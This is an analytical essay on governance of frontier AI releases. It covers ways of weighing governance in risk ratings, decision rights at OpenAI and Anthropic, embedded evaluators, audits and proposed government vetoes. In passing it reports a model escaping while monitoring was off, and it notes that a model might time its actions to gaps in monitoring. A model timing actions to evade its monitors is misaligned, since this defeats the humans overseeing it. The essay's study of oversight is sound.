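| Meta, February 2025 | High or critical risk after protections | "Critical" only if the model uniquely enables the harm | Veto |
| EU Code | Any single risk, or the overall risk, not acceptable | Developer defines the tiers; lighter checks for similarly safe models | Veto, with limits set by judgement |

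## Governance as a factor, and who can block a release

Most of the rules in that table end with someone judging whether, for example, safeguards are sufficient or a risk is acceptable. Governance determines who makes that judgement and who can overrule it.

Governance differs from the other factors because it affects attackers and models only indirectly. A safety committee, for example, affects whether a filter for dangerous requests is switched on and whether anyone should believe the report that the filter works.

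The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the first effect. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitor could not catch anything while it was off, however well it had performed in trials. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover every deployment.

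The second effect is on the reliability of the ratings. Suppose 80% of the factors assessed should be rated 4. Independent assessors give a 4 to 95% of those and, by mistake, to 10% of the rest. A team rating its own work also gives a 4 to 95% of the factors that should get one, but to 60% of the rest. A 4 is then correct 97% of the time when it comes from the independent assessors and 86% of the time when it comes from the team. If the ratings are statistically independent, the chance that three 4s are all correct is about 93% for the independent assessors and 64% for the team. Plan A's three 4s come from an organisation that rates its own work.

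### Four ways to count governance

A developer could treat governance as one weighted item, as a multiplier on every safeguard, as a cap on the overall rating, or as a condition to meet before rating anything else. The table applies each option to the two plans. For the multiplier, Plan A's safeguards are assumed to operate only 70% of the time and to stop 98% of misuse attempts when they do, while Plan B's are assumed to operate 90% of the time and to stop 90% of attempts when they do.

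| Treatment of governance | Plan A (4, 4, 4, 1) | Plan B (3, 3, 3, 2) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted item (25%) | 3.25 | 2.75 | Governance adds to safety separately from the other factors |
| Multiplier | Stops 69% of attempts | Stops 81% of attempts | Governance affects how often safeguards operate |
| Cap (one level above governance) | 2 | 3 | High ratings are hard to believe when governance is weak |
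| Prior condition (at least 2) | Not rated | Goes on to be rated | Ratings are not worth collecting without adequate governance |

Plan A ranks first only when governance is a weighted item. This approach is hard to defend for a release decision, because it assumes that Plan A's filters are worth the same whoever runs them. It also gives credit for good governance even when every other rating is at the bottom. Such a plan (1, 1, 1, 4) averages 1.75, although a good committee would presumably refuse to release a model under it. Weighting makes more sense for grading companies, as SaferAI does, because the grade is partly a description of how the company is run.

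Using governance as a multiplier is sound if the developer multiplies measured shares instead of ratings. Multiplying a 4 for safeguards by a 1 for governance does not give the share of attempts stopped. If a safeguard stops 90% of attempts when it is running, but runs only 70% of the time, it stops 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of attempts. The other 37% get through, compared with 10% if the safeguard always ran. Improving the safeguard to stop 99% of attempts when it is running would raise the share stopped only to 69%, whereas running the original safeguard 95% of the time would raise it to 85.5%.

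This means that part of the dispute about Plan A can be settled from logs. If Plan B's safeguards run 90% of the time, Plan A's stop more attempts as long as they run at least 83% of the time. Outsiders can help check these figures. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when two outside researchers began testing the system. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, became mandatory in August for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

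Applying the multiplier to each safeguard separately can badly understate the risk. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each run 70% of the time and stop 90% of attempts when running. About 5% of attempts get past all three if the safeguards are off at unrelated times, but about 30% do if one management failure switches them all off together. Poor governance could plausibly cause such a failure, since the same people often decide when each safeguard applies.

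The calculation also assumes that attempts happen at random times. An attacker who can tell when monitoring is off will wait for that moment, and a model might too. The governance multiplier doesn't belong on every factor. Governance doesn't change what a model can do, so there is no reason to multiply the capability margin by it, though weak governance may be a reason to doubt the measurement of that margin.

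A cap accounts for that doubt by limiting how much credit a developer gets for ratings that nobody independent has checked. Unlike a weighted item, it gives no credit for governance alone, so a plan rated 1, 1, 1 and 4 gets a 1. Plan A's safeguards may still be excellent when the cap lowers it to a 2, so they do not necessarily perform like those of a plan that earned 2s. As with the minimum rule, the overall rating hides any improvement beyond the cap, so the developer should also report the uncapped ratings.

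A prior condition has nearly the same result for Plan A as a veto, but the developer has to fix the approval process before the other factors are rated. Under a veto, executives see three 4s and a 1, and someone will argue that the 4s excuse the 1. A prior condition prevents that argument by withholding the other ratings until governance passes. The drawback is that somebody needs to know whether the filters work on a model already in use, even when its governance is poor. A prior condition also treats governance that barely passes the same as excellent governance.

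These treatments can be combined because governance has more than one effect. A developer could first require a few things that are easy to check, such as a named person outside the team who can stop the release. It could then measure how often each safeguard operates in practice and use that share in its risk estimates. A separate governance rating would then add little, and the developer would not have to decide how many points of governance equal one point of safeguards.

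### Governance in twelve published frameworks

SaferAI's scores suggest that many developers would fail even a modest prior condition, at least as their frameworks are written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a median of 20% for governance. The peer ceiling is 75%, and the gap of 55 percentage points is the largest of the four dimensions. One explanation in the paper is that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, companies could close much of this gap without new research.

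The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without much detail. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

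These scores rate documents, and a company may have an internal auditor whom its framework never mentions. A zero therefore means that outsiders cannot rely on there being one. A developer or regulator that used the scores as multipliers would wrongly conclude that safeguards at seven companies never operate. A zero is more useful if governance is treated as a prior condition, because it identifies a company that still has to show who checks its work. The company can then meet the condition by naming those people.

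Conversely, an organisation can change while its framework stays the same. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Nobody could have settled the matter by reading the company's framework, which had not changed. A governance rating therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a fresh check before each major release.

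### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision on an ordinary release, either alone or with one other person. The table lists the written rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
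| Role of the board | May review and reverse decisions | Learns of decisions promptly; must approve some of them |
| Who changes the policy | Leadership, after the group's recommendation; the board may reverse it | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting a separate trust |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient, but leadership can also decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a release by withholding its advice.

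The board is the stronger check. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, can demand reports from leadership. Zico Kolter chairs the committee. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, would join it. On paper, this arrangement is better than Plan B in the running example, where a committee could only advise, because the board can overrule management.

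Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the policy, approves relevant deployment decisions and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The officer and the chief executive receive the risk report and internal criticism of it. After approving the report, they send it, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's share structure.

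Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to the dangers that competitors' models create anyway. If that argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. A stricter rule makes sense here because such an argument can justify a release even when Anthropic considers the total risk high.

A power to reverse a decision is weaker than a requirement to approve it. If OpenAI's board is busy, poorly informed or divided, the release goes ahead, whereas a release that needs approval from Anthropic's board or trust would wait in the same situation. Anthropic's policy gives neither body a vote on ordinary decisions, although a company's board can normally overrule its chief executive.

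Whoever decides whether competitor comparisons play a "major role" therefore determines whether the extra approval is needed. The policy gives questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the extra approval is meant to check. The officer could in good faith treat a comparison as minor and never trigger the vote. Sending every report to the board and the trust reduces this risk because either can object to the classification, but only after the decision. It would be safer to let the trust decide whether its approval is needed.

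### Whether a company can bind itself

A veto rule can fail without anyone openly breaking it, because the people it constrains may reinterpret or change it. The arguments over OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models and Anthropic's narrowed security standard were both about this problem. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so the company had to apply a rule it had planned to replace.

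Companies in a young field normally amend their policies often, and this does not by itself show that they are weakening their rules. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company that never corrected its policy would also worry outsiders. However, SaferAI found that some commitments at various companies had weakened without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a policy or weakens it unless the company publishes a change log with reasons.

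How strongly a rule binds a company depends partly on how long the rule takes to change. If a company can amend a veto in a month, the veto can delay a release against the company's wishes by about a month. Publishing changes in advance makes a rule somewhat more binding. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows publication up to 30 days after a material update, by which time a model released under the new rule could already have millions of users.

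It also helps if different people make and apply the rule. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an ordinary release but need the board's approval to amend the policy. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and leadership decides, both on releases and on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the board may reverse either kind of decision. A company could go further and never apply a weaker rule to a model it has already begun to assess. That would remove the strongest temptation, which is to change the threshold after seeing the result.

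Staff can also help enforce a rule. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. If executives plainly ignored a threshold, it would be hard to keep 200 people quiet about it. This safeguard is less useful against a gradual change in what "acceptable" means, because each employee may see only a small step.

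California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague rule is hard to violate, and a company that properly amends its rule first may avoid a violation. The fine is also small compared with a leading model's revenue.

A company's own veto is best understood as a promise that is damaging to break. It can bind executives who care about their staff, reputation or board, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes hold back a release even when no published rule forces it to. The veto gives much less protection in the case that matters most, when a release is worth a great deal and executives sincerely believe that the rule is out of date.

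### Assessors and auditors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside organisations that would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo Research points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

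Outside researchers' access is real but limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their own controls. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

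The rules on publication matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm information, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

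When ratings are combined, embedded assessors help most by making the ratings more credible. They can check whether a score of 4 is justified and how often a monitor runs, but a bad finding does not by itself decide whether a model is released. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in company decisions. A simple remedy would be to require leadership to answer each serious finding in writing before release. The company would still make the decision, but the evidence would be harder to ignore.

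Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review, but requires it only when the risk report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic can make its decision without waiting for them. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

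Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors a month before the criteria for the audits are settled.

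Illinois has gone further by legally requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first state law of its kind in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A yearly audit is too slow to block a particular release, since OpenAI launched two Astra models within three months. But it could reveal that a company often overrides its own safety group, which would be a good reason to trust its next ratings less.

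### Two proposals for a government veto

None of these assessors or auditors can stop a release. Two proposals connected with Anthropic would give the US government that power, but on very different terms. One is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model under the draft only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

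In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

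The main difference is when the government can act and how much it has to prove. A test of imminent catastrophe suits a model that is about to cause an obvious disaster, but it works poorly for the cases in the frameworks, where nobody can say when or whether harm will come. If a court required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would be applying a 50% threshold, which makes sense only if wrongly releasing a model does no more harm than wrongly delaying one. If wrongful release does ten times as much harm, as assumed earlier for vetoes, the threshold should be about 9%, and the court would let through every model with a risk between 9% and 50%.

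One argument for an outside veto is that a company's executives gain from a release and choose many of the people who advise them on its safety, while much of the harm would fall on others. On its own, a company also could not change a veto set in law. If the law covered every developer, companies could no longer argue that pausing would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic's policy reflects much of this reasoning, since it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

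Opponents can reply that officials will know less than the company and may be slow, cautious or open to political pressure. A government that can block a dangerous model could also block one because it disliked the developer. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could benefit if the rules cost smaller competitors more than they cost Anthropic, whatever Amodei's motives. A national veto also cannot stop a developer in another country, which is why Anthropic's policy asks governments to harmonise their standards.

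Adding a government veto to a company's own review is like letting either of two assessors fail a factor. It blocks more unsound plans but also more sound ones, which is worthwhile if a bad release would be very harmful. The benefit shrinks if officials rely on the company's own report, so they need something like embedded access for the veto to justify blocking more sound plans.

An independent board committee with the power to refuse approval would fix Plan A's governance score of 1 without a government veto. It would also cost less and probably have better information. The argument for a government veto is stronger if the company can rewrite the committee's rules or appoint more agreeable members, or if the directors believe that refusing would only help a competitor.
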